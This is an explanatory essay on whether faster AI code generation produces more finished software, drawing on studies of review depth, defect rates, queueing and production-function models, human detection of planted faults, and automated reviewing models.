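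Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to a figure like 341.4%. A firm can make review faster by keeping changes small, improving its tests and giving reviewers tools that help them understand a change. It can also raise the limit below which changes need no human approval, or set a target for time to merge that people then meet. Time to approval falls in each case, so a manager who sees only that number can't tell how the firm reduced it.

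The company in He and colleagues' study shows that this concern is realistic. Its overall cycle time improved in 2026, but its substantive reviews remained slower than before. The company could see this difference only by looking at the speed and depth of review together. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for review coverage and depth alongside their output targets, and track the code that people no longer read.

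### Have more defects got through?

If people review a smaller share of the code, more faults might reach users. He et al. looked for this in reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. After developers adopted AI, reverts did not rise as a share of their own pull requests either.

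This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only when somebody notices the fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. If an AI-written change makes the export button drop accented letters, a customer might not complain until three months later. By then other code may depend on the change, so an engineer would write a small fix and the logs would contain no revert. If no customer complained, the fault would not appear in the logs. Reverts are also a poor guide to code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

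The share of reverts can also be misleading because it can fall while their number rises. Under the researchers' model, a typical developer's reverts had increased by 40% by April 2026, but the share fell because that developer's total pull requests had increased by 80%. A manager who cares about the quality of the average change should look at the share, but a customer affected by the failures has more reason to care about the number.

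Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features or pull requests overall. This could mean that AI-written code needed more repair, or that developers had time to fix old faults. He et al. could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Some of the growth may also be an artefact, because they classified changes by title and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

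They tried another test to get round this. If AI-written changes contained more defects, the developers who submitted them should have opened bug fixes in the same codebase more often soon afterwards. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also more likely, by nearly as much, to open a pull request for a new feature, which a defect would not cause. The developers seem to have been busier in general. The test can't link a fix to the lines it repaired, so it would miss a modest increase in defects. It would also miss fixes that a colleague made.

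According to Woodruff, the firms Chen and Stratton studied recorded no significant change in bug reports per developer after adopting agents. He thinks this suggests that reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending them back. The near doubling in requests for changes fits that reading, but it could also mean that agents submit worse code, and both could be true. However, a count of bug reports treats a misaligned button the same as a day-long outage, and the paper contains no data on outages or other incidents.

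The flat results therefore mean different things in the two studies. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, people did more review work, which may have kept the number of bugs steady. At the company in He and colleagues' study, a smaller share of changes got a human review, so human effort is a less likely explanation. The revert rate there would look the same whether AI reviewers caught the faults instead, the code was no worse than before, or the faults had not surfaced by April 2026.

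Some vendors report that quality has fallen. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Faros AI found 9% more bugs on teams with high AI adoption, but also 98% more merged pull requests. If both figures have the same base, those teams had about 45% fewer bugs per merged pull request. Faros AI also found no measurable improvement in the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure in service. This rate is closer to what users experience than a bug count is.

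According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, analyzed 28 million test workflows and found that activity rose by 59% but the success rate of builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A build is an attempt to assemble and test the program with a new change in it. The lower success rate suggests that developers and agents are submitting more broken code. But the tests stopped that code before it reached anyone, so the figure can't show whether more faults got past review.

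To measure how lighter review affects users, a company would have to use incident records to trace each outage to the change that caused it, then check whether a person had commented on that change, approved it without comment, or never opened it. It would also need to compare changes of similar risk, because reviewers may already read the riskiest ones more closely.

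## Why does faster code writing produce so little extra finished software?

At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the amount of code grew much more than the amount of finished work after the firms adopted coding agents. An O'Reilly essay describes how this looks inside a team, where pull requests and commits are rising but items that managers marked "in progress" six weeks ago are still in progress. According to the essay, this is because AI has made work much easier to start but not much easier to get ready for users.

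### The arithmetic of speeding up one step

Suppose a feature takes ten hours. Writing the code takes three, and agreeing what to build, testing, reviewing and releasing take the other seven. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the feature takes 8.5 hours. If writing takes no time, seven hours remain, so the team can finish 10/7, or about 1.43, times as many features as before.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it. Let P be the share of the original time that the improved step took, and let S be the number of times faster that step becomes. If the whole job took 1 unit of time before, it now takes (1 − P) for the unchanged steps plus P/S for the improved one. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

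speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/S)

As S grows, P/S shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − P). If P is 0.3, the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Writing code ten times faster already gives a speed-up of 1.37, so an even faster model would add little.

The law assumes that the other seven hours stay the same. If the reviewer needs an extra hour because the author can't explain the code, the limit falls to 10/8, or 1.25. With three extra hours, the gain disappears. AI could also shorten the other steps, for example by helping with tests, which would raise the limit.

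The calculation also assumes that people spend the hours they save on the remaining steps. If different people write and review the code, and the reviewers are already fully busy, the firm would produce no extra features even if writing code took no time, until some of the writers started reviewing. To get the gain, a firm needs to shift labour from coding to review, which is the shift Chen and Stratton found.

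### Why a small rise in submissions can cause long waits

Amdahl's law counts hours of work, but a change also spends time waiting for someone to look at it. A simple queue model shows how that wait depends on review capacity. Changes arrive at random times, and reviewers take them in order. The length of each review varies randomly, so the time already spent on one gives no clue to how much longer it will take. In this model,

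mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where the time runs from a change's arrival to the end of its review.

The formula is easy to derive for a team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 8. Let T be the average time in days from a change's arrival to the end of its review. At 8 arrivals a day, an average of 8T changes are waiting or under review. A new change has to wait for those reviews and then its own, and each takes a tenth of a day. So T = (8T + 1)/10, which gives T = 1/2, or half a day.

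If submissions rise to 9.5 a day, the average change takes two days. Submissions have grown by less than a fifth, but the delay has quadrupled. The team used to clear the backlog from busy days on quiet ones, and now it has almost no spare time to do so.

When 12 changes arrive each day, the formula no longer applies, because the team can review only 10 and the backlog grows by two every day. The team receives 50% more changes than it did at first but finishes only 25% more. Any further increase in submissions lengthens the queue without adding to the finished software.

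Real backlogs rarely grow for long. Authors may stop submitting changes, or the firm may move people into review. Reviewers may also lower their standard and so get through more changes. The growth in silent approvals at the company studied by He and colleagues may be an example of this.

In the model, if arrivals double from 8 to 16 and capacity doubles from 10 to 20, the average time falls to a quarter of a day. At Chen and Stratton's firms, review labour grew slightly more than pull requests did, so waits should have shortened if each change had needed as much work as before. Waits lengthened instead, which suggests that the average change had become harder to review.

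### How much of the gain reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain in code writing carries through to released software. They combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

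Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are busy, so comparing their output before and after adoption would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and had opened a pull request on the matching date one year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it without leaving a public trace.

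They then compared the growth of each pair, much as He and colleagues compared adopters with their coworkers. If an adopter's commits rose by 125% and the match's had risen by 25% a year earlier, the estimated effect is 100% of the adopter's earlier output. (A commit is a bundle of related edits that a developer saves together.)

The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. As a check, the researchers applied the method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting gain, but adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting gain of about 23%. Some of the measured AI effect may therefore come from busy periods rather than from AI, though the gain from interactive agents is several times larger than the gain from Docker.

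| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

The paper's headline figures are cumulative gains of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. These match the sums of the rows above, so they combine results for different people, such as those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and agents in 2025. The release figure also includes nothing for autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. The gap is still large when those agents are left out of both totals, with about 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

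The percentages are also averages across individuals, so they can be much larger than the growth in total output. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from interactive agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%.

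### Why the gains shrink at each layer

The researchers explain the pattern with what economists call the weak-link argument. When the steps of a process depend on each other, the step with the least capacity limits the output, even if machines do all the others for nothing. Their version treats software production as six layers, which are the rows of the table. Each layer after the first combines the output of the layer below with effort at that layer, such as checking, coordination and design:

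output = [α × (output from below)^ρ + (1 − α) × effort^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α sets the importance of the work arriving from below, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of review. If σ is close to zero, a layer needs code and effort in nearly fixed proportions, so extra code is almost useless without extra effort.

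AI can enter the function through the effort term:

effort = B × (time spent producing) + min(AI output, φ × time spent reviewing)

B is the factor by which AI multiplies a person's own work, and φ is the amount of AI output a person can review in an hour. If agents produce 40 pull requests and a developer can review five an hour for four hours, the function counts 20 of them, and the rest add nothing until somebody reviews them.

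Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity σ from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only at the first layer. They took the 228% rise in lines of code as given and searched for the values that best reproduced the smaller rises at the five later layers. The best fit for σ was 0.25. They found that a 1% rise in the work a layer receives from below raises its output by about 0.75%.

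A simpler example shows how restrictive an elasticity of 0.25 is. It gives the work from below and the human effort equal weight, so it is an illustration and not the researchers' estimate. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If the work from below grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the layer's output grows by

(½ × A^−3 + ½)^(−1/3)

If AI produces unlimited output at the first layer, A^−3 falls to zero and the next layer's output grows by a factor of (½)^(−1/3), or 1.26. Production after one human layer therefore rises by at most 26%. The second human layer receives 1.26 times as much work as before but produces only (¾)^(−1/3), or 1.10, times as much output. After the third, the gain is 4.6%.

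How much unlimited code could raise output depends heavily on the elasticity. According to Demirer and colleagues, the limit after one human layer would be 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 700% at 0.75. The limit also depends on the weights. With the researchers' own weight of 0.75, unlimited code would raise output by 59% after one layer and about 9.5% after all five. Their formula gives a gain of about 9% from the extra code that autocomplete actually produced, so in this model even perfect autocomplete would have added almost nothing more.

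Agents increase finished software more than faster code writing alone does, because they also help at later stages, where fewer human steps remain before release. Autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests by more than the number of commits because they open pull requests themselves. A modest improvement close to release can therefore produce more finished software than a huge improvement in code writing.

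The 0.25 estimate is best treated as a rough figure because it comes from fitting two values to five results for one tool from 2022, on the assumption that every layer works the same way. The formula also keeps human effort at each later layer fixed, although developers who write code faster can move some of their hours to testing and review. The researchers call the model highly stylised and its evidence suggestive.

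A reviewer of Demirer and colleagues' paper, writing on the computing blog Muratbuffalo, doubts that software development resembles a production line, since one commit may alter fifty files, but reaches a similar conclusion using Amdahl's law. The reviewer treats the rise in commits as the speed-up of one step and the rise in releases as the speed-up of the whole job, then solves for the share of work that got faster. That share is 32% to 36% for each generation of tools. If only 35% of the work gets faster, the whole job can speed up by at most about 1.5 times. The reviewer finds this share plausible, expecting most developers to say they spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code.

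### Other explanations for the gap

Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from the pattern of gains. They did not measure how long changes waited or how many hours people spent on the later steps, and other causes could produce a similar pattern.

Releases may be a poor measure of finished work. On GitHub, a release is a numbered, packaged version of a program. A team that publishes one every month will record twelve a year, even if AI doubles the number of features in each. The calculation also divides by each developer's average number of releases in the weeks before adoption, so it had to leave out anyone who had none. That excluded most of the sample, including anyone who published a first program thanks to AI.

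App stores give some idea of what those exclusions leave out. Apple's store received roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month, then recovered to 60,000. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. These totals don't show how much of the growth AI caused, but they suggest that the supply of new software has grown by more than 30% in some markets.

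Much of the new software has few users, however. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. AI may have made it worthwhile to start projects that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. If so, some of the extra commits belong to projects that their developers had good reason not to release, and faster review would not lead to their release.

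Weak demand could have the same effect. People have limited time for apps and find them through search rankings and recommendations, so more apps may divide the same attention. A developer who expects no new users has less reason to finish another project. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate weak demand from low quality.

The effect may also take time to appear. The study covers barely a year after agents became common, and releases rose gradually after adoption. Users then need time to find a new app, and its developers need several rounds of feedback to improve it. If delay is the main cause, the gap should narrow in later data even if people review code the same way.

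AI's wordy coding style accounts for some of the gap at the first layers, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop from commits to releases. The researchers found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers do not seem to have split the same work into more commits.

The bottleneck probably explains more of the gap inside companies than on public GitHub. Chen and Stratton directly observed longer waits and more review labour, neither of which weak demand for apps would cause. But the typical adopter in the GitHub study made only about two to four commits a week before adoption, and many may work alone or in their spare time. Testing and polishing their own programs is more likely to slow them down than waiting for a colleague.

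Firms need to know which cause applies to them before they reorganise. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also thinks AI can ease some later steps, such as approval paperwork, if they do not require technical or institutional knowledge. These measures would help a firm with a queue of useful changes, but would do little for one whose extra features nobody wants.

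### The temptation to release unchecked work

In the production function above, AI output that nobody reviews is worth nothing. A firm has another option, which is to release it anyway. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will find this option more and more attractive. Their theoretical model compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

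cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. Experience is the skill that lets an expert spot the mistake sooner. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It checks the result only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety.

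If computing power doubles, the cost to automate a task halves, but the cost to verify it stays the same. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this range of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

This example, with invented figures, shows why a firm might knowingly release work from that zone. An agent's change saves the firm $100 of engineering time, and a check that would catch any fault costs $60. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of $10,000 in damage, an average loss of $100, but customers would bear 70% of it. The firm expects to gain $70 if it skips the check and $40 if it pays for it. Counting customers' losses, skipping the check gains nothing on average, so society would be better off if the firm paid for it. Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability because it would align the firm's interest with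 society's.

They also expect the cost to verify to rise as people lose practice. In their simplified model, the long-run stock of experience equals the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which they lose skills. If agents take on half of that routine work and people don't replace it with deliberate practice, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles.

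Firms have responded in different ways. Human review fell at the company He and colleagues studied, which fits the prediction, but the firms in Chen and Stratton's study put more labour into review. Defect counts held steady in both studies, but this doesn't show whether the theory is right, because it predicts that the damage will stay hidden for a long time.

### Does checking have to stay human and expensive?

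The theory depends above all on verification remaining a human job. Catalini and colleagues make this partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, for example when somebody turns it into an automated test, they count it as execution rather than verification, so only work that still needs a human is left in the category.

For example, a reviewer might check by hand that an export button keeps accented letters. Once an engineer writes a test for this, a machine can repeat the check thousands of times at almost no cost. The firm then spends less on checking overall, even though verification, in the theory's sense, is as expensive as ever. A firm therefore needs to know how much checking people must still do after checks like this are automated, and whether that amount is growing or shrinking.

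Under the feedback-time formula, the cost of checking can also fall quickly. A customer might take three months to notice a missing accent, but the test finds it in seconds. Some results are inherently easy to check, and Catalini and colleagues cite mathematical proofs, which a person can confirm without knowing how the machine found them. They accept that better monitoring can shorten feedback times elsewhere, but they expect automation to advance faster. Their model assumes this difference in speed instead of measuring it.

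Their account of experience is also too pessimistic, because in the equation people gain experience from routine work and practice but never from verifying. Reviewers do learn from reading changes, and some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed relied on it to keep track of their product. Reviewing may teach less than writing does, but a model in which it teaches nothing will overstate how quickly skills decline.

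AI reviewers are the most direct challenge to the assumption. Catalini and colleagues include them, and let the cost of a check fall towards zero as computing power grows. They argue that the saving is deceptive because the checking model may share the writing model's blind spots. Suppose 100 changes contain 10 faults, and a reviewing model usually catches 80% of faults. If its misses are unrelated to the writing model's mistakes, about 2 faults get through. If the two models share the misunderstanding behind 7 of the 10 faults, at least 7 get through, even though the firm believes it has checked everything.

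The theory represents this extra risk with a multiplier "much greater than one", but the paper does not estimate it. Its size matters a great deal because, if models that review code mostly make different mistakes from models that write it, cheap automated review would be a real saving, and the cost of checking could fall along with the cost of writing.

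## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

The savings from automated review would not be worth it if people catch faults that models miss, so it matters what share of faults people catch. Researchers can't measure this from company logs, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewed code contained. Instead, they plant faults in a program, ask developers to review it and count how many of the planted faults they report.

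### Detection rates in code that people wrote

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers small programs to review, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. They had planted 48 faults across twelve versions of these programs. One fault made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16. Most of the others made the code harder to read or maintain. Developers working without AI help found 50% of the planted faults in the median review.

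These conditions were easier than a normal review in some ways, because the programs needed no specialist knowledge and the developers could run them and their tests. But the study also left out very obvious faults, such as crashes, so reviewers of real changes might find a larger share of the faults.

In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of detecting a fault (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were lowest for the two longest programs. The odds for one of them, a set of text-handling functions of 426 to 509 lines, were about an eighth of those for a maze generator of 75 to 164 lines. The result for the other long program could be due to chance, and six programs are too few to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Still, the pattern agrees with earlier research. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* summarises studies that link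 defect detection to the size of a change and how widely it is spread across files.

Years of programming experience made no measurable difference. The reviewers had not worked on these programs before, so the experiment couldn't measure how much familiarity with the code helps.

Reviewers who catch few defects may still find many other kinds of issues. Tufano and colleagues cite a study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues that reviewers found concerned matters such as documentation and structure, and 23% concerned faulty behaviour. Bacchelli and Bird found a similar imbalance in the comments they sorted at Microsoft.

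### People checking an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each participant asked a coding agent to write six functions and could then read the code, run it, edit it or question the agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first version of each function. Two were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on to the next function, though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

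Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share they fixed varied widely:

| Group or situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Beginners | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| Hardest task | 8% |
| Easiest task | 75% |
| First three tasks | 28% |
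| Last three tasks | 51% |
| Straight after a visible failure | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then a correct function | 9% |

Skill in Python helped, but experience with coding agents did not. Participants may have improved in the last three tasks because of practice, or because the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly between the two halves, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had just seen their mistakes.

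Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects. But participants who found the defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking.

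The gap between the easiest and hardest tasks also limits what a second reviewer can add. Suppose half of all defects are like the easiest task and half like the hardest, so one reviewer catches about 42% on average. Two independent reviewers would catch 94% of the easy defects but only 15% of the hard ones, or about 55% overall. They would catch 66% if each reviewer had the same 42% chance of catching every defect.

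Some researchers have proposed that people review short statements of what the code should do instead of the code itself. One such statement is an assertion, a line that raises an error if a condition is false. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They were roughly as confident in both kinds of judgment.

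Approval at these rates improves the code only slightly. If 10 of 100 assertions are wrong, the programmers would approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Review would cut the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7%, but it would also discard 23 correct ones. The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

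Kaufman and Murali also added comments that explained what the assertions did, but these did not help overall. Participants were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with accurate ones, yet more confident than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5). This is a reason to be cautious about the better-written descriptions that now accompany AI-written changes.

Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code seems to make them spend longer on it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gave 32 software practitioners code written entirely by people, but labelled some segments as AI-generated. Eye tracking showed that participants looked longer at the labelled segments, by up to 60% for more complex code. However, their eyes moved in jumps of the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly.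 The study did not measure whether the extra time helped them find faults.

### Why a reader misses a fault

To find a fault by reading, a reviewer has to work out what the code does in a particular case while remembering what it should do. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so this becomes difficult when the relevant details are spread over many lines.

One function in Kaufman and Murali's experiment returns the elements that two lists share, listing each once. An incorrect assertion for it doesn't remove repeats. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error. To notice this, a reader has to think of a list with a repeated element, then work through the assertion while keeping track of both lists. When ten developers explained their reasoning aloud, they often compared the assertion with the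 documentation piece by piece instead. This is easier, but a reader who does it can miss a mistake in how the pieces work together. Limited working memory is a plausible reason for the shortcut, although the experiment did not measure memory.

Reviewers also often lack context. Houck describes a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which understanding the reason for a change was one of the three main challenges in review. Only 26% of the developers said they always wrote a detailed description of their code. In Khojah and colleagues' study, the AI label included a prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants used to check or understand the code. But more context won't solve the whole problem. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the full requirements and still missed most silent defects.

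Reviewers' attention also fades. In a pilot study, Kaufman and Murali found that participants began to lose attention after ten judgments, so they stopped at ten. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a visible failure seemed to put people on guard, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately afterwards, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, it would be a serious problem for reviewers of agents' code, who usually see many good changes between bad ones.

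*3100 Opinions* cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agents' pull requests approved more and commented less over time. In its own analysis of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if more changes now get a human reviewer and each reviewer looks less closely.

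People may also rely too much on a system that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Much of the evidence comes from outside software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of automated systems in aviation and monitoring overlooked problems that the system failed to flag, and also followed its incorrect advice. In an experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

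Experiments like this may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

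Professional developers do show something similar in code review, however. Tufano and colleagues gave some reviewers a ChatGPT review to start from, which identified 42% of the planted faults on average. The median reviewer found 50% of the faults with or without it, though reviewers who kept ChatGPT's findings and searched as well as the unaided reviewers should have found well over 50%. Reviewers who had the ChatGPT review mostly looked at the lines it commented on, and they saved no time. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated comments only after they have submitted their own.

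Developers also sometimes watch an agent work instead of checking the result. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that for 23% of prompts, developers followed the agent's progress live and then did not check its changes or explanation any further.

### Does tidy code hide faults better than untidy code?

Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* makes the common argument that AI-written code reads well, so reviewers approve it quickly and miss its faults. AI-written code does tend to be simpler. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions, one written by a person and the other by a model from the same description. The models' functions were about half as long and had about half as many branches, which are points where a program chooses between two paths.

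Studies differ on whether AI-written code contains more serious faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in code from three models than in human code. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of vulnerability that was significantly more common in coding agents' pull requests than in people's. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found a significant difference between agents and people in only one quarter, with a small effect. The agents may do better in these comparisons because they can test and revise their code before they submit it.

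None of these studies shows whether reviewers miss more faults when the code is tidy. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a tidy and a messy version of one program, without telling reviewers who wrote either. Khojah and colleagues varied only the label, while Dissanayake and colleagues and Kaufman and Murali had no human-written code for comparison. The 39% detection rate for the agent's silent defects also can't be compared with the 50% rate for human-written programs, because the participants and faults differed.

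The argument may still be partly right. Reviewers treat strange code as a warning, and tidy code doesn't give them one. One of Khojah and colleagues' participants said that oddly complex AI code "immediately jumps out at me". A function may also be short because it leaves out a necessary check, and a missing check is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no line to read. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* advises reviewers of AI-written code to look for missing validation and insecure defaults more than for excessive complexity.

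### Faults that appear only when the code runs

Some faults are hard to find even with careful reading because recognising them takes information from outside the change. A reviewer can find the wrong number base in Tufano and colleagues' converter from the code alone. But suppose a repaired export button loads a customer's whole table into memory before writing the file, which works for three rows but fails for ten million. The reviewer can see the line that loads the table, but won't recognise the danger without knowing how large customers' tables are. If the repair also renames a column, it may break another team's program that reads the exported file, and the diff contains no reference to that program.

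New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) argues that AI-written code is especially prone to such faults. New Relic, which sells software that monitors running programs, commissioned a survey of 200 managers and executives at US organisations that use AI to write software. Of the respondents, 94% rated AI-generated code as higher quality than human code at review. But 78% reported that production incidents had increased over the past year, and 82% had seen at least one production problem from AI-generated code in the past six months.

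The survey is weak evidence for New Relic's argument because it records managers' opinions, not the causes of individual incidents. An organisation that releases more software will probably have more incidents even if the code is no worse. Some of the failures may also come from faults that a careful reader would have found, since 62% of respondents said their teams often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. All respondents help decide which software their organisations buy, and New Relic recommends that they invest in the kind of product it sells.

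In a survey of code reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 10.9% said they trust them more. The survey of managers asked different questions, but managers' high ratings can't be taken as the view of the people who read the code.

New Relic also says that AI-generated code introduces about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues. Help Net Security attributes this finding to New Relic's study, but New Relic links to CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people, using its own classification of issues. It counted issues in submitted code, and these issues may never cause a failure when the code runs.

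### What is review worth if it finds few defects?

If reviewers miss half or more of the harder faults, review may always have been partly a formality, and companies would lose little by dropping it. Houck gives this view some support, noting that long before AI wrote the code, reviewers argued over minor points and left serious problems unexamined.

Whether catching faults alone justifies the effort of review depends on how serious the faults are. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault and reviewers catch 4 or 5 of them. At 40 minutes per change, reading all 100 takes about 67 hours, or 13 to 17 hours for each fault caught. That is worthwhile if the fault would have stopped customers from working for a day, but hard to justify if it would have misaligned a button.

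The same hours of review also improve the code's structure and documentation, and help the reviewer learn the code. It is unclear how much structure and documentation will matter if agents do most of the later work. An approval given at a glance brings none of these benefits, so the objection is strongest against the silent approvals that have become more common.

Review also makes a second person answerable for the change. The experiments show that a confident approval is weak evidence that the code is correct, so a second person's approval offers less protection than it seems to. But the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Reviewers who expect to answer for a failure may read more carefully if they have enough time.

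## Can reviewing models, tests and proofs take over from human readers?

In the experiments with planted faults, developers missed at least half the faults. An automated check therefore doesn't have to be perfect to find as many faults as a human reader. But it won't help much if people spend hours sorting through its false alarms, or if it misses the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

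### How a reviewing model works

A reviewing model receives the diff as text, with instructions on what to look for. Some tools give it only that, while others also let it open the rest of the codebase, look up earlier changes to a function or run the tests. With that access it could find, for example, that another team's program reads the file an export button produces.

The model then lists suspected faults and the lines they concern. A tool can filter this list, for instance by asking another model to argue against each finding or by running the code to see whether the fault occurs. The remaining findings appear as comments on the pull request. *Agentic Code Review in the Terminal* (2026) found that reviewing agents that explore the codebase make more precise comments but spend a lot of effort on exploring and validating.

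*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a strict version of this process. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and used Claude to translate it into Rust. One instance of Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the diff but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks a model that has just written code is biased towards accepting it, as a human author is.

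In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible, but a model instance reviewing it found the fault.

However, hiding the writer's reasoning can remove information the reviewer needs. If an export function leaves out empty rows, for example, the diff alone doesn't show whether the customer asked for that.

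### Detections and false alarms

Recall and precision describe a reviewing tool's accuracy. Recall is the share of real faults it flags, and precision is the share of its comments that point to a real fault. Neither means much without the other. For example, a tool that comments on every line has perfect recall, but it is useless because most of its comments don't point to a real fault.

A review tool with low precision takes up engineers' time. If it posts 200 comments a week and 49% are correct, engineers have to dismiss 102 wrong ones, which takes eight and a half hours at five minutes each. After that many false alarms, they may also start to skip the comments, including the correct ones.

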